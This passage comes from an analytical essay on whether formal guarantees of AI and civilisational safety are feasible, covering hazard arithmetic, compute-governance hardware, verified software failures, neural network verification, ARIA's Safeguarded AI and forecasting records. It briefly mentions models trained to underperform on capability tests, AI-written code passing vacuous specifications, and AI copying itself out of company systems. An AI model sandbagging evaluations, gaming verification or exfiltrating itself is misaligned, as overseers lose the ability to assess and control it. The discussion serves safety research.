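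Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt. Just as governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer, they can control DNA synthesis equipment, screen orders and investigate suspects, with AI to help them. He thinks this will work in the short term, but that it depends on the dangers arriving slowly enough. Experts can be badly wrong about how fast dangers will arrive. Admiral William Leahy, who called himself an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

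Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists or how hard it would be to defend against. Verifying AI systems wouldn't answer these questions, since they are about physics and biology. A guarantee for civilisation would have to show either that no such recipe exists or that nobody willing to use one could get hold of it.

### Risks that add up over time

Years add up much as developers do. The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before. A hazard of 0.01% a year sounds small, but over a thousand years it gives a risk of

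1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

through the same compounding as in the per-step error formula for world models. The table gives the chance of survival for four patterns of hazard:

| Yearly hazard | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.01%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 60% | 0% |
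| 0.1% in the first century, then halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

As long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. If the hazard halves every century, the first century adds 100 × 0.1% = 10%, the next adds 5%, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%, which gives a chance of survival of about e^(−0.2), or 82%. In the third row, the centuries add 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, which has no finite total, so a falling hazard isn't enough if it falls too slowly. The difference matters less over a limited period. Under the third pattern, humanity would still have about a 24% chance of lasting a hundred million years.

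The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his example, in which the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth in each later one. These risks add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is slightly over 90%. Ord compares the total risk to a budget that all generations must share. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year for a trillion years gives a total risk of about 1%.

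### Whether the risk will fall

The arithmetic gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Many people who think current risk is high also believe in a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this belief in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. And if risk is high now because technology has become so powerful, more powerful technology should make it higher still.

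Thorstad finds the arguments for a steep fall in the hazard unconvincing. One is that humanity will become wiser or more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a single world state would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do, and he thinks the hazard would have to fall by much more than that. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, and the hazard falls towards zero. However, the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

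Others are more optimistic. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophes to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues, among other things, that cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could stop biological attacks, and that local production would let industry regrow after a disaster. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that even if the risk stays constant, it might be far below 0.1% a year, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that figure, 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is still only 37%.

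The same reply quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. That seems right for an estimate, but a guarantee requires a proved limit on the hazard in every future period. Nobody can currently prove such a limit for the 2300s, when the main dangers may come from technologies nobody has thought of yet.

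### Institutions that never drift

Thorstad sets aside, as too complicated for his paper, the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest version of this case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

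Human institutions drift from their original goals because their members die, change their minds and misunderstand their predecessors. An institution staffed by AI systems could avoid much of this. It could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and restore any copy that changed. If its staff disagreed about what an old instruction meant, they could consult a stored copy of an AI that understood the original intention. If the institution had most of the world's military and economic power behind it at the start, it could also prevent rivals from overthrowing it.

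Digital storage can be this reliable. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a billion-bit file, compares them every day, and restores each bit to the majority value. Each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, an error lasts only if the same bit flips in two of them between checks, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. Over a million years, that would still corrupt roughly a million bits. With seven copies, the same bit has to flip in four of them, and the chance of even one lasting error in the file over the same period is about 1 in 80,000. The hazard falls extremely fast as the institution adds copies, which is what a finite sum requires.

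This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a hacker who could change one copy might be able to change them all. The calculation also covers only the stored text, not whether the AI systems act on it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions are technically feasible if people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. Meeting that condition is the hardest part of guaranteeing that AI is safe, so the paper can't serve as the basis for such a guarantee.

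The institution's stability would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If people had been able to build one in 1700, it might still be enforcing slavery. If it allowed amendments, its goals could drift again, and somebody might use the amendment process to take it over. A civilisation locked into bad values would survive, but it would still suffer an existential catastrophe because it would permanently lose most of its potential. The most plausible way to make extinction very unlikely for millions of years could therefore cause another of the outcomes that a guarantee is supposed to prevent.

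### Guaranteeing that nobody builds it

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence aim to prevent a catastrophe by ensuring that nobody builds a dangerous AI system. This approach doesn't need a world model or a definition of harm, but somebody has to be able to check that no developer on Earth is building such a system.

One way to check whether developers comply is through the specialised chips they use to train large AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor can sign statements about what the chip has done. Any attempt to open the enclosure erases the secret key that makes the signatures valid, and can also destroy the chip. Processors in different enclosures can combine their records, so a developer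 could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.

The same hardware could enforce rules by confirming a chip's approximate location, blocking large computations that lack a valid licence, or requiring several governments to approve a big training run. The processor could also disable its chip unless the owner installed a software update about every three months, which would let governments change the rules as they learned more.

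These are proposals, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Even a perfect version would cover only the chips that contain it, so it could not show that nobody had trained a model above the limit on other chips. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a group with 10,000 unmonitored chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach it in about four months. To rule this out, inspectors would need a reliable count of every advanced chip in the world, including those made before the rules took effect.

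The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a developer could stay under the same limit and train a model that would once have needed about a thousand times as much computation. The hardware could instead test what a model can do and stop its training if it did too well. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem. They suggest the hardware might be able to verify that no such training had taken place, although doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be hard.

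A ban's risk of failure also accumulates over time. If there is a 1% chance each year that governments abandon it or somebody evades it, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The hardware could make cheating harder, but it can't keep governments in agreement, since a large enough group of them could change the rules that the chips enforce.

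## What happened to systems that were formally verified

Since the 2000s, computer scientists have proved several substantial programs correct, and others have since tested and attacked them. The proofs cover only narrow claims, mostly about what a single program does. The results are still relevant to wider claims, because some of these systems failed even though their proofs were correct.

### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

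seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a computer can do. Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly language, which is tiny for an operating system. Designing and writing it took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

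The proof for the seL4 microkernel shows that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, but the proof still depends on the hardware being correct.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested formally verified software against skilled attackers in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In one test, the attackers started with control of the helicopter's unverified camera software and couldn't get from there to the flight controls. The engineers had verified only part of the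 helicopter's software, but that part confined the rest. This is good evidence for surrounding a large unverified system with a small verified one, but it doesn't show that the helicopter was safe to fly, since hacking is only one possible cause of a crash.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into processor instructions, and its developers proved that the translation preserves what the original program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. A difference meant that at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point.

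Some of CompCert's bugs came from its front end, which reads the C code and which the proof didn't cover at the time. Others came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. Certain PowerPC instructions can only hold numbers between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with numbers outside that range. The group found no bugs in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers had many bugs there.

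### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most detailed study of failures is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines that keep copies of data on several servers. Such systems have to stay consistent when servers crash or messages go missing, and they are notoriously hard to program correctly.

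By reading the code and testing it under bad conditions, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, although the group looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind. The table sorts the 16 bugs, and CompCert's mistakes, by what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Distributed systems | CompCert |
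|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 2 bugs | None found |
| Faulty trusted base | 3 bugs in the verification tools | Mistakes in the unproved front end |
| False assumption about the environment | 11 bugs involving messages, disks or memory | Missing limit in the processor model |

The eleven bugs in the last row could also count as faults in the trusted base, the parts of a system that the proof assumes to be correct. They arose in the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. But each came from a false assumption about what the program would encounter. Chapar relied on the network to deliver each message only once, so when a message arrived twice, an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data.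 Verdi could also run out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because its proof did not account for memory use.

Two of the three faults in the verification tools could have let incorrect programs pass. One of these occurred if the operating system sent a signal to the running verifier.

The two specification bugs are harder to detect because nothing malfunctions. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the system no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. A bank using the altered program might have charged a customer twice for one payment. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. Competent people thus disagreed about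 what the specification should say, even for a system with a fairly clear purpose.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to estimate general failure rates. Their location is still encouraging for software engineers, because they were at the boundary, where the code and specifications came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for this boundary that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, and IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting layer. A guarantee about civilisation would have a much larger boundary, because it would have to include every assumption about how people, institutions and other AI systems respond to what a verified system does.

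### What engineers proved about the Perseverance lander

A correct proof can still leave many causes of failure uncovered. In Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by software bugs, but the proof didn't cover the parachute, the ground or the computer's hardware.

Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one breakdown of the causes, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% risk of failure to 40%. That is a large benefit for a space agency, but the proof of the software covers none of the remaining 40%. The successful landing doesn't extend the proof to those risks either, because it was one success in circumstances that will never recur exactly.

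### AI-written proofs and the shortage of specifications

Verifying a small kernel took 20 person-years, so verification was too laborious for most software. AI is removing that obstacle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

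Lean checks every step of such a proof, but somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean is the intended one. This is manageable for VP ≠ VNP because mathematicians agreed on the definitions decades ago. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so somebody has to translate its users' rough idea of what they want into logic. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that this translation becomes the bottleneck as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs.

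An AI system can easily produce code that passes verification if the specification requires little or nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a method from an earlier study to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve small programming problems in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. On one set of 164 problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement about their result. For those programs, the verifier had mainly checked that the code was well formed and would finish. Because the method's instructions hadn't asked for requirements about results, Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report the 99.1%, not the method.

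A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ties every program to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another.

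Existing software is harder still because new code has to fit into a large program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real repair tasks. In one task, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram, and the specification requires each side of the frame to line up with the outermost data point. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the tasks without a formal specification, but about a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still flawed. With a correct specification, it solved 95%.

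When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Other errors in AI-written specifications are easy to miss, such as an incomplete condition on a program's inputs (*LiveFMBench*, 2026). The experiment suggests that verification improves software considerably when somebody supplies the right specification, but that current AI doesn't reliably supply one.

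Ma and colleagues test each specification on programs they know to be wrong, including the original faulty code and copies of the repaired code with one small change. If a wrong program passes, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues recommend the same kind of test, which would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification. But the test finds only the omissions that the chosen programs reveal. To test a specification meant to rule out existential catastrophe, people would have to invent dangerous AI systems for it to reject, and it could reject all of those and still accept one that nobody had imagined.

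Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people informally intend. Ammann likewise expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. Her programme at ARIA is therefore developing tools that help people audit both, for example by showing unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

### How large a neural network anyone can verify

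All of these proofs concern ordinary software, which programmers wrote line by line. A neural network is a long calculation that uses numbers, called parameters, set by training. Verifying a network usually means proving that inputs within one range always produce outputs within another. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property. For an image classifier, it means that changing a picture by less than a set amount never changes the label.

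Most verifiers calculate limits on each layer's output, using the same sound over-approximation as before. Suppose two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x + y and x − y, and the next adds the two results. The total is always 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. A crude verifier stores only that x + y and x − y each lie between −2 and 2, so it calculates that the total lies between −4 and 4. If the requirement is that the total never exceeds 3, the network meets it but the crude verifier can't prove it.

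The calculated limits can quickly become looser as a network gets deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a crude method for some of the steps, the limits were off by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. A more precise verifier can split the problem into cases until it reaches an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

In 2025, the networks in an annual neural network verification competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest was an image classifier, and some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. The tools did not solve all the problems the organisers set. One set of problems was devoted to vision transformers, which use the same basic design as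 language models. Its two networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, though two other sets included vision transformers in networks with more than 200,000. Verifiers can also have bugs, and under the strict scoring rules, three of the seven tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

The properties checked in the competition are far from "causes no harm". For example, one problem uses a network with about 4,000 parameters to recognise when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that the small network gives the right answer throughout a box of such numbers. The box contains many variations of a sentence, but nobody has proved that it contains every way of asking the question. The proof also doesn't cover the language model.

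Researchers have proved only very limited properties of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and tried to certify that tiny disturbances wouldn't change its next word. It used 50 samples for each size of disturbance, and one version of the method certified two samples for which an attack could change the next word. At this scale, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified only whether a model correctly closes a quotation mark, and did so for a specially constructed component instead of the model's original mechanism. Proving a property for every possible text is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only feed in texts and observe the answers must, in the worst case, try every possible text.

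Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function used in some networks. Its exact value never falls as x rises, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 when x is 15 and slightly lower when x is about 15.000003. Such discrepancies can be large enough to invalidate proofs. Manino and colleagues therefore tested eight tools that check the actual code, using 912 examples with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

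The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used testing library, notes that even a very small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids this by turning what neural networks have learned into ordinary verified programs. The talk expresses doubt that such programs could match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If they couldn't, people would keep using neural networks for those tasks. The guaranteed safe AI framework can also avoid the problem by checking a network's outputs instead of the network, but this requires a model of what the outputs do. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition that takes a step in that direction, in which tools verify how a physical system behaves when a neural network controls it.

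### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA has run since 2024 and expects to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas like energy while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a mathematical model. He hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

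In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its competition to fund a dedicated team to develop AI that could build the models and proofs, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

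Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director, and her thesis of May 2026 completed the change by redirecting the £18 million meant for machine learning to mathematical tools that any AI system can use. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but continued the existing ones. The programme's website says that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

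None of these reasons shows that gatekeepers are technically unworkable. The funding was cancelled partly because AI systems were learning to do formal work without special help, which is good news for the approach. But the programme hasn't demonstrated a gatekeeper for a powerful general-purpose AI, so it doesn't show that one is feasible. The clearest setback was to the political aim, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that run behind it, and anyone can download a dangerous open model and run it without one.

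Cybersecurity is a better match for what verification has already achieved. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, with HACMS as the precedent. Other experts also see a use for narrow proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), based on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One suggested use is preventing an AI system from copying itself or other data out of a company's computers without permission.

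Unlike a gatekeeper, a verified firewall protects its owner whether or not other developers cooperate. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker's AI, however capable, can't get past the firewall by violating the verified rules. The attacker might still persuade an employee to open the water system's valves, or do harm without using a computer network.

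## Experiments and forecasting records on societies and AI progress

A guarantee about civilisation needs a limit on how people could react, and that limit would have to rest on evidence about how predictable societies are. Researchers have measured this predictability in a few experiments and forecasting contests, and have also scored forecasts about AI.

### Songs, families and monthly trends

Only one history happens, so it is hard to tell whether events could easily have gone another way. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several histories side by side in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where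 they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

A song's share of the downloads varied more from one world to another than between groups of people who chose independently. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, and the worlds differed even more. Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not alone remove this unpredictability.

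In both experiments, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent listeners produced, so it was predictable that there would be big winners, even though it was hard to predict which songs they would be. Humanity's survival could resemble either kind of question. A forecaster doesn't need to know which accidents and decisions will happen if many different ones would all lead to the same outcome, but does need to know which of three companies will get ahead if the outcome depends on that.

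Individual lives are also hard to predict, even with a lot of data. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report on a contest they ran, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. They gave 160 teams up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

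The contest measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well. The entries were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so agreement between teams was not evidence that they were right.

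For evictions and job losses, the errors were largest for the families that experienced them. To see why, suppose 6 families in 100 are evicted, and a model gives every family a 6% chance of eviction. The model is right on average, but the six evicted families account for 94% of its squared error. Its predictions are close for most families but don't identify the exceptions, and a guarantee against catastrophe is about exceptions.

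Trends across a whole society might be easier to predict, since individual differences partly cancel out. The Forecasting Collaborative tested this in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of US data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They then forecast the next 12 months for whichever measures they chose. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second round with newer data.

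The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three crude methods: repeating the historical average, assuming random steps from the latest value, and extending a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on one measure out of 12 in the first round and on five in the second. In the first round they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public. The scientists' second-round forecasts of polarisation had about twice the error of the straight line. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

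The scientists' forecasts covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made the task unusually hard, but a guarantee about civilisation would have to hold in unusual years too.

### From ordinary outcomes to rare disasters

These studies leave open the possibility of proving a limit on what a society will do, because a limit doesn't always require a prediction. If the music site had withdrawn each song after 500 downloads, the hits would have been just as hard to predict, but the rule built into the site would have made it certain that no song would pass 500. A civilisation would need something similar, such as a physical barrier that no group of people could get around. Institutions are much easier to get around than a download counter.

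The studies undermine the hope that enough data about people would eventually produce a model good enough for a proof. The Fragile Families teams had data on thousands of similar families and knew the outcomes for half of them. No comparable data exist on civilisations that developed advanced AI and whether they survived.

Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be unreliable on the most serious questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

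### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Some philosophers and economists have argued that certain social predictions are impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that new knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will later discover. Predicting a discovery completely would mean making it, so anyone who had described a working transistor in 1900 would have invented it. Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, and he thought the same limit applied to any calculating machine that tried to predict its own future results.

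The argument is convincing but rules out less than it might seem to. People can predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content, as when they bet on whether someone will solve a mathematical problem by a certain date. They can also identify limits that hold whatever anyone discovers, such as that no future engine will put out more energy than it takes in. Popper himself accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

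His argument does count against any guarantee that depends on the details of future technology. To prove that there is no "recipe for ruin" (Nielsen's phrase), one would have to know either every future recipe or a law of nature that rules out recipes for ruin, and nobody knows of such a law.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can also react to forecasts about themselves. If a poll predicts a landslide, some of the predicted winner's supporters may stay at home. If the forecaster adjusts for this, the new forecast will cause a new reaction, which calls for another adjustment, and so on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

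Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, found a way out. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

R(P) = P.

Suppose the forecast P and the outcome R(P) are both probabilities between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then R(P) − P is at least zero when P is 0 and at most zero when P is 1. Since the difference can't jump, it must equal zero for some P between 0 and 1, and publishing that P gives a correct forecast.

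Take an invented certificate that states the risk of catastrophe from an AI system. If the certificate gives a low figure, people become careless, and if it gives a high one, they take precautions. Suppose that publishing a risk of q, for any q up to 10%, makes the true risk

0.10 − 0.9q.

Publishing a certified risk of 1% would then produce a true risk of 9.1%. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 0.10/1.9, or about 5.3%.

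Correcting the certificate after each reaction is a poor way to find that figure. Starting from 1%, the certifier would publish 9.1%, then 1.8%, then 8.4%, and would need 36 revisions to get within a tenth of a percentage point. If people reacted a little more strongly, so that the true risk was 0.11 − 1.1q, a correct figure would still exist at about 5.2%, but the revisions would move further and further from it. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complain of a similar confusion by the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public after a series of failures.

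A guarantee, unlike a forecast, only has to state a figure that the true risk doesn't exceed. In the first example, any certificate of 5.3% or more does that. A certificate of 8% would produce a true risk of 2.8%, and one of 10% would produce 1%. No certificate below 5.3% can be true, however good the engineering, unless something changes how people react. Accuracy also conflicts with safety here, because the accurate certificate of 5.3% leaves more risk than an exaggerated one. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly and still be a bad one to publish. Exaggeration probably wouldn't work for long, because people would learn to discount the certificates.

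The certifier also has to know R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that forecasters may never find the correct figure even if it exists. If people react only half as strongly as the certifier expects, the true risk is 0.10 − 0.45q. A certificate of 5.3% then produces a risk of 7.6%, so it is false even though it was correct for the reaction the certifier expected.

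In other cases, people do whatever they expect others to do. A forecast that AI companies will race might make them race, while a forecast of restraint might keep them all cautious. Either forecast would be correct if published, so forecasters can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Palacio-Vera finds that in such groups, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility.

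Continuity is also a real restriction, because laws often contain thresholds. Suppose a government bans any AI system with a published risk of 5% or more, and the true risk is 1% under a ban and 8% without one. Publishing a figure below 5% makes the true risk 8%, and publishing 5% or more makes it 1%, so no published figure is correct. A certificate that the risk is at most 5% would still be true, because publishing it triggers the ban. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

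Perdomo handles the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random between several figures. In the example, publishing just under 5% about four times in seven and exactly 5% the rest of the time would make both the average forecast and the average risk about 5%. He also shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing R in advance. It learns by publishing forecasts and observing what happens, and its error after n observations is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Reducing the error to about one percentage point would take something like 10,000 observations. This is practical for predicting heart disease, where a hospital sees thousands of patients, but we can observe only one civilisation's reaction to a safety certificate.

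### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed comparing participants' accuracy on questions that would be settled in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would test whether people who predict the near future accurately also do so for later years.

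In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first scores. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

That November the institute launched a continuing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. According to a summary by Victoria Bazir, the panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize.

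A single surprise like the Olympiad result proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But several informed people have recently underestimated AI progress, including the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and notes that they can solve important open problems in mathematics.

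Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that people who simply extended the trend had expected AI to beat top forecasters in 2026 or 2027, which looks about right. This fits the Forecasting Collaborative's finding that simple models based on past data did relatively well. However, extending a trend can't show when the trend will break.

Errors in forecasting AI progress also affect estimates of risk. The superforecasters of 2022 more than quadrupled their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If they underestimated how fast AI would improve, then by their own reasoning their original estimate was probably too low.

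### AI systems as forecasters

AI might improve on these records. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The comparison isn't quite direct, because the institute had to extrapolate from the superforecasters' most recent predictions, made in 2024.

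*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time, so the result was in effect a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. They still had an advantage as individuals in the 2026 contest, where four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best.

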